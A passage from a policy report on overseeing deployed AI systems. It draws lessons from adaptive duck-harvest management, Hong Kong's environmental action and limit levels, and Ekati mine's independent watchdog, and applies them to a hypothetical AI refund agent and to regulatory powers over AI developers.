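where the likelihood is how probable the observed count would be if the model were right. In an invented example with two models of equal weight, the additive model predicts 7.0 million mallards and the compensatory model predicts 7.8 million. The survey finds 7.2 million. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 million, the likelihoods are proportional to

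e^(−0.5 × (0.2 ÷ 0.4)²) = 0.88 and e^(−0.5 × (0.6 ÷ 0.4)²) = 0.32.

The additive model's weight rises from 50% to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.32), or 73%. A second year with the same errors would raise it to 88%. The rule determines how much each year's count changes the weights, so people don't have to settle that by debate.

By 2007 the weights favoured the additive hypothesis, and the Service's strategy had become more cautious than in the early years. For the main mallard population, the scientists now use one integrated model and update its parameters every year, which serves much the same purpose as updating the weights. In 2024 they estimated 6.61 million of these mallards and 5.16 million ponds, and the strategy prescribed liberal rules for the 2025 season. They expected hunters to take about 11% of the adult males.

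The preset list probably helped the programme as much as the mathematics did. The Service based the first three sets of rules on ones it had used between 1979 and 1993, so everyone knew roughly what they meant. It could also remove sets from the list, and in 2003 it dropped a "very restrictive" set because the expected harvest was almost the same as under the restrictive rules.

Even so, people could argue about a threshold. In 2003 the Service agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Five years later it removed Alaska's ducks from the population it counted, so it had to lower the threshold. Subtracting the old Alaskan figure gave 5.25 million, but simulations suggested that this threshold would make closed seasons 70% more frequent in the central United States. The Service settled on 4.75 million, which kept the strategy's expected performance unchanged.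 That was a reasonable way to convert the number, and the Service published its reasoning. But it looked for another number only after learning that the first would probably close more seasons, which is when a manager's judgement most needs checking. If the retailer ever redefines a wrong payout, it should choose how to convert its threshold before anyone knows what number that method gives.

### Weaknesses in the duck programme

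The managers have hardly ever had to use the other sets of rules. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 12* reviews 25 years of liberal regulations, and its *Waterfowl Season Outlook* forecasts liberal rules again for 2027–28. The mallard estimate for 2026 was the lowest in 33 years, according to Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026), although the total number of breeding ducks was close to its long-term average. Scientists quoted in the outlook blame drought and lost wetlands rather than hunting. They may well be right, but Ducks Unlimited's members are largely hunters, and the programme cannot check this explanation against a continent where ducks are not hunted.

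Using the same rules every year also gives managers little new evidence about other rules. The Service learns passively, which means it picks the rules that look best and doesn't vary them in order to learn. Johnson and Kendall (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, calculated that this should do nearly as well as deliberate experiments, given the Service's models and limits at the time. The retailer has more reason to experiment because it can do so on a tenth of its complaints for a week, whereas the Service would have to give hunters worse rules for a whole season.

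The programme also lacks an emergency plan. Managers now choose the rules before the spring survey that precedes the season, so a bad drought can arrive after the decision, which worried biologists in the Mississippi region in 2021. The programme's environmental impact statement had called for criteria for changing the rules in "extreme situations", but by late 2023 nobody had begun to write them, according to the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* (2024). Federal officials had indicated that they could only close the season, not shorten it, and officials will hesitate to do something so drastic.

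Participants at the same meeting discussed "an emerging crisis" for the whole programme. Budgets had been flat for more than ten years, so surveys were shrinking, and state officials complained that the federal government was pushing costs onto them. When the pandemic stopped the main surveys in 2020 and 2021, scientists filled the gap with the models' predictions. That is acceptable for a year or two, but a model cannot be tested against its own output. Some members regretted that the programme had not tied its administrative and financial support more explicitly to commitments to monitor. The retailer could make that link by treating an overdue review as a bad result.

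In 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service simplified the paperwork for authorizing migratory game bird hunting. It had been publishing at least four rulemaking documents a year, and from 2018 to 2025 the final one came out on average seven days before the season opened. Under its *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), the Service still reviews the data and decides on harvest levels every year, but it issues a memorandum to the states only every three years, or sooner if the decision rules call for a change. The first memorandum covers the seasons from 2026–27 to 2028–29, according to the Service's August announcement, *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026). The new process separates applying an agreed rule, which should be quick, from changing the rule, which should take longer. However, hunters and conservationists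 will probably have fewer formal occasions to object.

### Which conditions AI deployments share

Johnson and Pine recommend seven questions for deciding whether a problem suits adaptive management, and would use another method if the answer to any of them is no. The refund agent does fairly well:

| Question | Duck hunting | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision maker have the authority to act? | Yes, under federal law | Yes, over everything except the supplier's model |
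| Does the decision recur? | Every year | Every day |
| Can people agree on measurable objectives? | Mostly, though the first objective proved too narrow | Only if sales and finance managers compromise |
| Is there a finite list of actions? | Four sets of rules | Caps, tools, builds and staff approval |
| Can scientists model the response? | Yes, after decades of data | Roughly, from rival explanations of the errors |
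| Can monitoring tell the models apart? | Yes, with expensive surveys | Yes, with many hours of checking |
| Can the decision change later? | Every year | At any time, unless customers depend on the agent |

The Service's objective for ducks was too narrow. The Service maximised the number of birds taken, but many hunters cared more about being able to hunt at all. The retailer's count of wrong payouts is also too narrow because it leaves out wrong refusals.

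Developers can't rely on monitoring and adjusting for a harm that could kill thousands of people, because they can't let it recur in order to learn from it. For such a harm, they should set strict limits in advance and use monitoring to check that the limits hold. The speed of change is another difficulty. Some duck managers already complain that their models use old data and lag behind a changing climate, and an AI system's uses can change much faster than the ducks' prairie habitat.

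Adaptive management is also harder when managers have nothing to compare their results with. Westgate and colleagues include Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona among their 13 projects, along with the duck programme. The dam's managers mainly act by releasing water, and they have no identical river for comparison, so they have to ask which of several models best explains what happened after each release. Other actions there have been just as hard to judge. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed thousands of non-native trout downstream to protect the humpback chub, an endangered fish. Trout became scarcer, but so did those in a stretch where nobody had removed them, and the river was getting warmer, which suits the chub.

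People also want different things from the dam, including electricity, native fish, trout fishing and sandy beaches, so a large water release can reopen the same arguments. The latest dispute is about smallmouth bass, a predator that can pass through the dam more easily as the reservoir level falls. Johnson and Pine warn that officials under pressure look for one authoritative forecast of how bad the invasion will be. They would rather see rival hypotheses, monitoring that can distinguish between them, and an advance plan for how managers would respond to each result.

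If a developer gives a new model to every user on the same day and complaints rise the following week, it has no similar group of users on the old model for comparison. It can avoid this by releasing the new model to some users first.

### Action levels and limit levels in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's builders have to decide on their responses before they start work. The government introduced a system of environmental monitoring and audit for the projects around its new airport in 1992, and later made it a legal requirement. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Technical Memorandum on Environmental Impact Assessment Process* describes up to three levels for each thing that the builder measures:

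- A trigger level, which is optional, gives early warning that conditions are getting worse.
- An action level indicates that the environment is deteriorating. The builder may need to act to keep the measurements from reaching the limit.
- Beyond the limit level, work must not proceed without suitable remedies, including a critical review of the equipment and working methods.

The builder also writes event and action plans, which set out in advance how to respond to each level. Suppose a company is dredging near a fish farm where the water normally contains 6 milligrams of silt per litre (the figures are invented). It might set its levels at 10, 14 and 20. At 10, the monitoring team measures again and tells the site engineer. At 14, the engineer slows the dredging and inspects the curtain that holds back the silt. At 20, dredging stops until the company has found and fixed the problem.

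This is stricter than the American drilling plan that required managers only to meet after a breach, and it requires more record-keeping. Before work begins, the builder sets the levels from measurements of normal conditions. In its regular reports, it must then list every exceedance (a reading beyond a level), review the reasons, describe its response, and record any complaints. It must also plot trends over the past four reporting periods, marked with the weather and the main work on site, and predict the impacts of the next three months. The predictions therefore stay recent, and readers can check each one against the next report.

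The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department requires an independent environmental checker to audit a project's monitoring, because the project's own environmental team does that monitoring. The checker also certifies reports on whether the builder has carried out the promised protections, according to the department's *EIA Follow Up*. The permit specifies the checker's qualifications, and the government can issue a warning or prosecute if anyone breaks the monitoring rules. But the company behind the project hires the checker, so the checker is independent of the monitoring team but not of the company.

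### Deciding what caused an exceedance

The system is weakest at establishing what caused a change. Hong Kong's impact monitoring is supposed to detect changes that "can be attributed to the project". If silt at the fish farm reaches 22 milligrams after a storm, the builder's team may conclude that the storm caused it, and the dredging can continue. The team may be right, but a busy harbour always has other possible causes, such as weather, passing ships or neighbouring building sites, and the people who write the first explanation work for the project.

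Some exceedances will have causes other than the dredging. Suppose the builder set its action level so that 5% of the readings before construction were above it. The team then takes readings at ten places three times a week for 13 weeks, or 390 in total. Even if the dredging has no effect, about 20 of them will be above the action level. A quarterly report that lists 20 exceedances and attributes none to the project is therefore believable.

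A report with 100 exceedances, all of them blamed on something else, is much less believable. Each explanation may sound plausible alone, but together they need to account for about 80 more exceedances than normal. An unusually stormy quarter might explain the excess, since one storm can raise readings at all ten places. The checker can test this by looking at silt levels in similar water too far away for the dredging to affect. If silt rose there too, the weather is probably responsible, but if it rose only near the dredger, the project probably is, even if nobody can prove the cause of any single reading.

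The retailer can compare the agent with the staff who still handle some refunds. Even if the comparison shows that a wave of fraud is to blame, the retailer is still losing the money, and its envelope sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 "whatever the cause". So the count alone should determine whether the retailer has to respond, and the cause should determine which remedy it chooses. The retailer will sometimes have to respond when the agent has done nothing unusual, but without this rule the product team could argue against responding to every alarm.

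The duck scientists' method can help to find the cause. Suppose the review finds about 15 wrong payouts per 100,000 tasks, and the assessors think it equally likely that the new build is to blame or that the complaints have changed. If the build is to blame, the old one should still make about 5 errors per 100,000 tasks. If the complaints have changed, the old build should make about 15 as well. The retailer sends half its traffic to the old build and reviews 50,000 of those tasks, which should contain 2.5 wrong payouts on the first explanation and 7.5 on the second. If staff find three, the Poisson likelihoods are 0.214 and 0.039, and the probability that the new build is to blame rises from 50% to

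0.214 ÷ (0.214 + 0.039) = 85%.

That would justify keeping the old build while the engineers investigate, but not ending the search for other causes. The calculation also assumes that one of the two explanations is right, and a third might fit better.

Managers should write down what they expect a remedy to do before they try it. An agent whose true rate of wrong payouts is 1 in 10,000 will sometimes make 16 in 100,000 tasks by chance. The next review of 100,000 tasks will find ten on average, even if nobody has changed anything. A team that rewrote the agent's instructions between the two reviews would naturally think it had solved the problem.

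### A response table for the refund agent

The monthly audit of 10,000 tasks tells the retailer when to take a larger sample. This table, in the style of Hong Kong's three levels, covers what happens next:

| Wrong payouts per 100,000 reviewed tasks | What the retailer does | What ends the response |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Continues the monthly audit | Nothing needed |
| 10 to 15 (trigger level) | Looks for a cause, and compares the agent with staff and with the assessed version | The assessors record a cause and a remedy, or a new review finds fewer than 10 |
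| 16 to 19 (action level) | Freezes updates and investigates | The assessors identify the cause, and a new review finds fewer than 10 |
| 20 or more (limit level) | Withdraws the payment tool | The agent passes a reassessment |
| Unknown, because the review is a month late | Freezes updates | Staff complete the review |

As the detection calculation showed, an agent exactly at its limit has about a 5% chance of reaching a count of 16. It would reach 20 only about once in 300 reviews, so a count of 20 leaves little doubt that the agent is over the limit. But an agent at twice its limit would reach 20 in only about 53% of reviews, compared with 98% for an agent at three times its limit. The action level is therefore important because it will catch many of the cases that the limit level misses.

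Staff should act on the day they find the 20th wrong payout, even if they have reviewed only 40,000 of the 100,000 tasks. Acting early doesn't create any extra false alarms, because the final count would have reached 20 anyway.

Freezing updates keeps the agent unchanged while people study it, and stops the product team from adding new problems before anyone understands the existing one. The freeze must also cover the supplier, or the model may change during the investigation. It should have an exception for restoring an earlier version or fixing a flaw that fraudsters are exploiting. A freeze does not itself prevent wrong payouts, but the retailer can lower the payout cap in the meantime to limit the cost of each one.

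After withdrawing the payment tool, the retailer can let the agent keep reading complaints and proposing decisions while staff make the payments. This also produces evidence for the reassessment. Staff have to decide these cases anyway, so the retailer can compare their decisions with the agent's proposals and send only the disagreements to a third person. Staff should decide before they see the agent's proposal, because otherwise they may just agree with it. The agent could get its tool back if it made no more than two wrong proposals in 63,000 tasks, the same test a new build has to pass.

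### When withdrawing the tool is too expensive

If the retailer withdraws the payment tool, staff will have to decide the 400,000 payouts the agent now makes each month. At three minutes each, that would take 20,000 hours a month, or about 125 people working full time. A retailer that bought an AI agent to save labour is unlikely to have that many staff available.

The retailer could prepare a simpler fallback. Ordinary software can pay a refund automatically once the warehouse has scanned the returned goods. If that covers 80% of payouts, staff would still have to handle the other 80,000 each month. This would take 4,000 hours and cost $80,000 at $20 an hour. An agent at twice its limit makes 200 wrong payouts a month, which cost the retailer only $8,000 at an average of $40 each.

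On those figures, a manager who cared only about this month's losses would ignore the table, but there may still be good reasons to follow it. Fraudsters share what works, so an unexplained doubling could become a tenfold increase within weeks, and the same fault might be exposing customers' addresses. If the managers don't find these reasons convincing, they should choose a milder response, such as having staff approve every refund above $50. They should do this calculation before adopting the table. If they first do it on the day of the 20th wrong payout, they will probably waive the rule, and then nobody will take the other rows seriously. The result would be very different for a hospital system that suggests drug doses.

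A narrower restriction is often enough. When complaints about independent sellers' goods made up 5% of the total, they led to 100 of the 148 wrong payouts. If the retailer sent only those 50,000 complaints to staff, it would need 2,500 staff hours a month, and the agent's wrong payouts would fall to about 48. The retailer can do this only if it has found the cause, which is another reason to start investigating at ten wrong payouts rather than 20.

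### Rolling back to an earlier version

If an update caused the errors, the quickest remedy is to restore the previous version. This would not have helped with the independent sellers' goods, which the previous version handled just as badly. The retailer should therefore run the previous version on recent complaints before ordering a rollback.

A rollback also needs preparation. The saved instructions, settings and filter rules are useful only if the contract requires the supplier to keep the old build available for long enough. The old version must also still work with the current order database. Engineers should practise restoring it, since an untested procedure may fail when they need it.

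The old version may also have faults that the update fixed. If last month's update closed a loophole that fraudsters had been using, restoring the earlier version reopens it, and they will probably try it again. A rollback is a deliberate change like any other, so someone should check the list of changes since that version, even if only for ten minutes. Returning to the assessed version is the safest choice if the assumptions in its register still hold.

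Responding quickly matters most when an update is bad. The agent handles about 33,000 tasks a day, so a build that makes a wrong payout in 1 task in 100 would make about 330 a day. If the retailer first sends the new build only 1% of tasks, it would make about three a day, and the other 99% of customers would still have the old build. Staff can check all of the roughly 330 trial tasks each day in about 17 hours of work. This trial will catch a disastrous build but not a slightly worse one, because even at twice the limit for wrong payouts, the agent would make only about one every two weeks in the trial.

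An AI system is harder to withdraw when people depend on it. A developer's model may be running inside thousands of other companies' products, including some that help doctors write notes or help blind people read their post. Switching it off overnight would leave those people with no time to find another service, but leaving it running may harm others. The developer can often close the model to new customers, remove its most dangerous tool, or move existing users to an older version that is still safe. But if attackers are already using a serious flaw, a three-month notice period would give them that much longer to exploit it. The developer should tell its customers in advance which kinds of problem would lead to immediate withdrawal, so that they can prepare.

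The customers also need a fallback, and it may be weaker than they think because staff can lose practice, as the doctors at the Polish colonoscopy centres may have done. A retailer whose staff have not decided a refund for two years may find they no longer know the policy well. If staff always handle a small random share of complaints, they stay in practice, and the retailer gets the baseline it needs to judge the agent. The retailer could also switch off the payment tool for one quiet day every six months to find out how long its own customers have to wait.

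## Deciding who monitors, who pays and who can order a reassessment

The retailer's response table will work only if somebody counts the wrong payouts honestly, has the money to do it, and can withdraw the payment tool even if the sales department objects. If the managers who launched the refund agent control the counting, the budget and the tool, they have an incentive to predict few mistakes and not to look for them. US government agencies have worked under similar incentives since NEPA became law.

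### Why agencies predict small impacts

In *Toward a Smarter NEPA*, Karkkainen argues that environmental impact statements are often long, expensive and uninformative. Nobody can predict a project's effects exactly, so opponents can always find a forecast to attack in court, and agencies protect themselves by writing more. Many agencies would rather not write a statement at all, and they can often avoid it by promising measures to keep the harm small.

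Karkkainen sees some good in this. He describes the impact statement as a "penalty default", a contract-law term for a rule so unattractive that people make other arrangements to avoid it. To avoid years of paperwork, an agency may protect a wetland by moving its road elsewhere. But the agency can avoid just as much paperwork by only predicting that the wetland will be fine, since NEPA does not require it to check afterwards.

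A simple calculation shows why that matters. Let C be what the agency saves by predicting a small impact, q the chance that somebody later proves the prediction wrong, and F what that would cost the agency. An agency that thinks only of its own costs gains from an over-optimistic prediction whenever

q × F < C.

Suppose a full statement costs $2 million (an invented figure). If the chance of discovery is 1%, only a penalty above $200 million would deter the agency. If monitoring would reveal the mistake half the time, just over $4 million is enough. Few governments would impose a $200 million penalty on themselves, but $4 million might be no more than the cost of repairing the wetland.

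Karkkainen proposes requiring follow-up monitoring and adaptive mitigation, in which the agency changes its protective measures if they fail. He would manage both with something like an environmental management system, a routine for setting targets, measuring results and correcting mistakes. Agencies would then depend less on a perfect forecast, because they would find their errors during the project's life.

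There are good objections to this remedy. A legal duty to monitor doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it, or do it well, as Portugal's missing reports and Biber's cases show. This suggests that someone other than the agency should check the monitoring. Monitoring is also a poor substitute for prediction when the harm is irreversible, as when a valley is flooded, so the remedy doesn't apply there. And agencies that expect to be checked may start predicting far more harm than they think likely, much as wind-farm developers do.

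The EU's Code of Practice gives AI developers a similar incentive by letting them skip independent tests of a model they judge "similarly safe or safer".

### The watchdog at the Ekati diamond mine

Canada had an outside body do the checking at Ekati, its first diamond mine. The operator has to drain lakes to reach the ore, and thousands of caribou migrate through the site twice a year. A federal panel that reviewed the plans from 1994 to 1996 concluded that most of the mine's effects were predictable, and that the company, BHP, would deal with the rest through monitoring and adaptive management. The approval therefore depended heavily on how well BHP monitored its own mine.

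In January 1997 BHP, the federal government and the government of the Northwest Territories signed a legally binding agreement that created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency. The Agency's *Consolidated Environmental Agreement for the Ekati Diamond Project* (2019) sets out the amended terms. The Agency is a non-profit society that acts as a public watchdog over both the company and the officials who regulate it. Under the agreement, it must exist until the site has been fully restored and any monitoring after closure is complete.

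The Agency has seven directors. Indigenous groups from the surrounding region choose four, and the company and the two governments jointly choose the other three after consulting those groups. These three may not be employees of the company or either government, and no director represents whoever appointed them. The company therefore helps choose the board but cannot control it.

In each of the first two years, the company provided C$350,000 of the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's C$450,000 budget, and one of the governments paid the rest. After that, the company alone had to supply "adequate financial resources". It negotiates the budget with the Agency, normally for two years at a time, and unresolved disagreements go to a formal dispute process. According to the Agency, the two sides needed a mediator in 2006 and 2008. Like Hong Kong's environmental checkers, the Agency depends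 on money from the company it monitors, but the company cannot simply decline to renew the Agency's contract.

The Agency can demand the monitoring data and argue its case before regulators, but it cannot fine the company, stop work or order a study. The company and governments must consider the Agency's recommendations seriously and give written reasons for any they reject.

The agreement also requires the company to publish an environmental impact report every three years, starting in April 2000. The report must compare the mine's actual effects with the forecasts in the original impact statement and evaluate the mine's adaptive management. Very few of the projects in Culhane's audit had anything like this. The Agency has 45 days to tell the territorial environment minister that a report is unsatisfactory. The minister has 90 days from receiving the report to decide, and can then issue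 a Minister's Report listing the faults, which the company has 60 days to correct. The company may therefore have about five months before it must replace an unsatisfactory report.

The minister can also demand changes to the company's environmental management plans. The company may respond with a detailed explanation of why no change is needed, an option it does not have when it must correct a faulty account of past events.

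### Persuasion or power

Ross, a director of the Agency since 1997, describes its best-known success in *The Independent Environmental Watchdog* (2003). Peter McCart, a fisheries expert and fellow director, used to read monitoring results during the board's policy debates. He noticed that oxygen under the winter ice of Kodiak Lake, next to the mine's camp, was falling quickly. Treated sewage and other inputs had added nutrients to the lake. The oxygen level was still satisfactory, but fish would die if it kept falling at that rate. The company diverted its sewage and pumped air into the lake.

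The company did this without being ordered to, because McCart was plainly right. He had the data because the agreement required the company to share it. A check that only compared each reading with a limit would have found nothing wrong. It would also find nothing wrong with a refund agent whose wrong payouts rose from 50 to 60, 72 and 86 in successive months, under a monthly limit of 100.

The Agency also used publicity. Between January 1998 and 2001, mining operations in the area led to the removal or killing of 16 wolverines, largely because poorly managed waste attracted them. The Agency called this a significant adverse effect of several operators combined. A regulator who examined only one mine's permit could have missed it. By early 2003, the Agency was satisfied that better waste handling had solved the problem.

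The Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency judged the company's 2009 environmental impact report unsatisfactory, and the minister issued a Minister's Report. According to the Agency, the company's later corrections dealt with most of its concerns. This is the clearest example at Ekati of an outside body getting an assessment redone, although the Agency needed the minister's formal power to do it.

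So the Agency succeeded mainly by persuasion, but its legal rights made the persuasion possible. McCart could not have noticed anything without the data, and a company that must answer in writing cannot simply ignore advice. Ross adds that regulators seem to work better when a watchdog monitors them.

The evaluations partly support a favourable view. The Macleod Institute's *Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency Evaluation Report* (2000), based on documents and interviews with 29 people, found that the interviewees respected the Agency's technical work, but it also found serious gaps in strategic planning, liaison and communication with communities. Ross agreed with much of this. He thought the company's first monitoring plans had been very poor and had become very good, partly through annual workshops that the Agency encouraged. But he listed three failures: the directors had not reported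 well enough to Indigenous communities, they had trouble agreeing among themselves, and they had damaged their relations with the company and officials by insisting on their independence. The Macleod Institute also concluded that the Agency's independence left it isolated.

This last criticism needs some care, because a watchdog that the company finds comfortable may have stopped doing its job, and Ross reports that relations improved while the Agency was still winning changes. But an adviser that can't give orders does need people to be willing to talk to it.

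A later evaluation, Northern Environmental Research & Development Service's *IEMA External Review* (2021), drew on 17 contributors, none of whom rated the Agency negatively on any subject. However, the Agency had commissioned the review, one contributor was its own executive director, and most of the others worked with it regularly. The ratings show that its colleagues valued it, but they don't measure whether it made the lakes cleaner.

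The same review found that the Agency did not track what happened to its recommendations. Its annual reports sometimes repeated a recommendation without mentioning the earlier one or the reply. Reviewers had made the same complaint in 2009. Without this tracking, nobody can say what share of the Agency's advice the company accepted, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether persuasion works. The reviewers also thought the Agency and its partners were avoiding some conflicts instead of resolving them.

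### When the company ran out of money

The funding arrangement depended on the company being able to pay. In February 2026 the operator left the chemistry results out of its monthly water report because of "financial constraints", according to Arctic Canadian Diamond Company's *Surveillance Network Program (SNP) Monthly Report, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2026). The company sought protection from its creditors on 1 May. Key environmental staff then left, and in June the company asked for more time to finish its wildlife report, according to Burgundy Diamond Mines' *Request for Extensions* (2026). No acceptable buyer came forward. A court appointed the accounting firm PwC as receiver on 14 July, and mining stopped, according to PwC's *Arctic Canadian Diamond Company Ltd., and Burgundy Diamonds (Canada) Limited* (2026).

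In May 2026 the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency found the latest three-yearly report unsatisfactory, with significant gaps in the 2022 to 2024 results for air, water, fish and caribou (*Environmental Impact Report 2025, Comments, Ekati Diamond Mine*, 2026). The company responsible for correcting it was insolvent. PwC later said it could not supply the 2025 data on lakes and streams. Cabin Radio's *PwC accused by regulator of direct non compliance at Ekati* reports that the monitoring contractor withheld the results because nobody had paid it. The Agency had a legal right to the data but could not get it from the company, which had never received the results.

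In late September the two governments asked Indigenous groups whether to end the agreement and dissolve the Agency, so that more money could go to cleaning up the site. Niemuth (2026), in *Gov't consultations underway on shutdown of N.W.T.'s Ekati diamond mine watchdog*, reports that the territorial government was paying for both the Agency and the cleanup from C$326 million that the previous operator had set aside for restoring the land.

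Shauna Morgan, a member of the territorial legislature, objected that C$12.8 million had been set aside in 2015 to run the Agency for about 34 years. The environment minister replied that the agreement allowed other uses for the money (Blake, 2026, *Minister says ‘tough decisions’ must be made over Ekati funds*). The sum equals about 4% of the money held for the clean-up. Marc Casas, the Agency's executive director, argued that oversight was most useful now, because the mine has ten open pits and no final closure plan (Blake, 2026, *NWT and Ottawa consider shutting down Ekati watchdog*). The governments had not decided by the time the Agency held its annual meeting in November (Blake, 2026, *Ekati watchdog holds annual meeting amid uncertainty*).

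The governments face a real dilemma, since money spent on oversight can't be spent on the physical clean-up. But the territorial government now manages the clean-up and is under pressure to keep costs down, so it would be closing the body that checks its own work. Cabin Radio's *NWT minister decides to shutdown Diavik watchdog by early 2027* reports that a similar board at the neighbouring Diavik mine is due to close by the end of March 2027.

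An AI company can also fail while people still depend on its system or use copies of its model. Whoever requires monitoring should therefore make the company set aside the money for it in advance, where later managers or ministers cannot spend it on something else.

### Who can compel an AI developer

The EU has the strongest standing powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can require documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or a serious risk needs investigating, the Office can test the model itself or have independent experts do so. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the Act, so they also cover developers that have not signed the voluntary Code. The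 Office has better information about signatories, because they must send it their Model Reports. Public funding makes the Office independent of developers, but it still learns about most problems from them.

US state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That fine is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so publicity may be a stronger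 deterrent.

Whistleblower protection gives officials a source of information that the company does not control. An engineer can tell officials that nobody has reviewed the safety tests for a year, whereas an incident report comes only after something has gone wrong.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An outside auditor may discover that a developer has not followed its own safety framework, but a developer that releases a model every two months will release six between audits. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do, the auditors will also have an incentive to keep the client.

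Government AI security institutes, such as the UK's, have public money and technical staff, and they test some of the most capable models before release. But the UK institute gets its special access by agreement with developers, so a developer that disliked its findings could offer less access next time. The institute also can't force a company to change or withdraw a model. Its position is like the Ekati Agency's, except that it isn't guaranteed data and developers don't have to reply to it in writing.

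People inside the company usually have the best access. In a common arrangement, the product team manages its own risks, a specialist team sets the rules and challenges it, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board instead of the executives they examine. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that internal audit would help boards learn about weaknesses in risk management that executives had missed or not reported. Internal auditors can read confidential logs and question engineers the same day, so they are good at finding problems early. But they depend on the company for their salaries, and a board that wants rapid growth may ignore them, so an outsider should be able to see their reports.

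| Who checks | Access to data | Who pays | Power after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekati's Agency | A right to the company's monitoring results | The company, until it failed | Can demand written replies, and ask the minister to order corrections |
| EU AI Office | Can require documents and test models | The public | The Commission can fine, restrict, withdraw or recall |
| California and New York officials | Published frameworks and incident reports | Developers bear most of the reporting cost | Fines |
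| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | An annual audit from 2028 | Probably the developer | None of their own |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with the developer | The public | None |
| Internal audit | Potentially everything | The developer | Whatever the board allows |

Some of these checks become much weaker once a system is released. An institute with early access to a model can influence its launch, but the developer has less reason to cooperate afterwards. California's report on a new model describes it at the time of release and may not be repeated if only the model's users change. A company's launch committee often disbands or moves on to the next product. Incident reporting, whistleblowing, annual audits and the AI Office's powers all continue after release, and drift makes them more important. A regulator that could only approve or refuse a launch could not respond when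 a growing share of the complaints handled by the refund agent concerned independent sellers' goods.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, showing that the government could take a released model off the market. Customers got the models back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) examines the episode and the policy around it.

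The legal ground was export control, which lets the department restrict sales of sensitive technology for national security and foreign policy reasons. The rules can also cover giving controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to close a service to everyone. Export control is therefore a powerful tool against an online product, although Congress did not design it to decide whether a risk assessment is still valid.

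An executive order the same month was much milder. It called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare argues that the government created a licensing system in practice anyway. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers will find it hard to treat such a request as optional when the government can force them to withdraw a model.

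The case is a good argument for a power that continues after release. If a model turns out to be dangerous, someone must be able to act within days, and the five months allowed at Ekati would be far too long. But developers and customers also need to know what would lead to a withdrawal and what would end it. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, developers cannot check their models against them beforehand, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

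A better rule would let officials suspend a model at once, but require them to give the developer written reasons within a few days and state what evidence would persuade them to lift the suspension. They could withhold details that would help an attacker. The suspension should expire unless they renew it, so that they have to look at the evidence again.

### What developers and their customers owe each other

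Even a well-informed regulator will see little of what happens between a model's developer and the thousands of businesses that build on it. The developer should assess what the model can do and how well its built-in safeguards work. The business that deploys it should assess the tools, permissions and customers it adds. Each relies on assumptions about the other's work. A retailer, for example, assumes that the developer will not change the model without notice, and the developer may assume that no business will let the model make large payments without a limit.

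European law covers part of this relationship. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give the businesses that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. Under the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, signatories should normally answer requests for further information within 14 days. Businesses that use a high-risk system will have to monitor it, tell its provider about serious incidents immediately, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk. The refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, so the retailer's duties to its supplier would come mainly from their contract.

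The Act sets no notice period for a new build, but the retailer can work out how much notice it needs. Its test for a new build uses 63,000 tasks, and if the agent pays in 40% of them, staff must check about 25,200 payouts. At three minutes each, that takes 1,260 hours, or about a month's work for eight people. A supplier that gives two weeks' notice and then switches off the old build would force the retailer to use an untested build or shut down the agent.

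The retailer could ask for these terms (the periods are only suggestions):

| Event | Who gives notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new build, or a change to built-in safeguards | Supplier | 60 days before the old version closes |
| An urgent security fix | Supplier | At once, with a description of what changed |
| A serious incident or new attack involving the same model | Supplier | Within 24 hours of confirming it |
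| A new use or tool that the supplier's terms treat as risky | Retailer | Before it goes live |
| A wording that repeatedly wins wrong payouts | Retailer | Within one working day |
| Evidence that the model, not the retailer's software, caused serious harm | Retailer | Within 24 hours |

Sixty days leaves a month to run the test and a month to fix any problems. The exception for urgent fixes is necessary because two months' warning of a security flaw would mostly help attackers. The contract should require the supplier to explain each use of the exception afterwards, so that it isn't used for ordinary improvements.

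A small retailer will have trouble getting these terms from a large supplier. It can still choose a supplier that keeps old builds available for a fixed period, and it can check the build number in its own logs every day. If the supplier refuses to identify its builds, the retailer will have less warning of changes and should therefore give the agent a lower payout cap.

### Dividing the work inside the retailer

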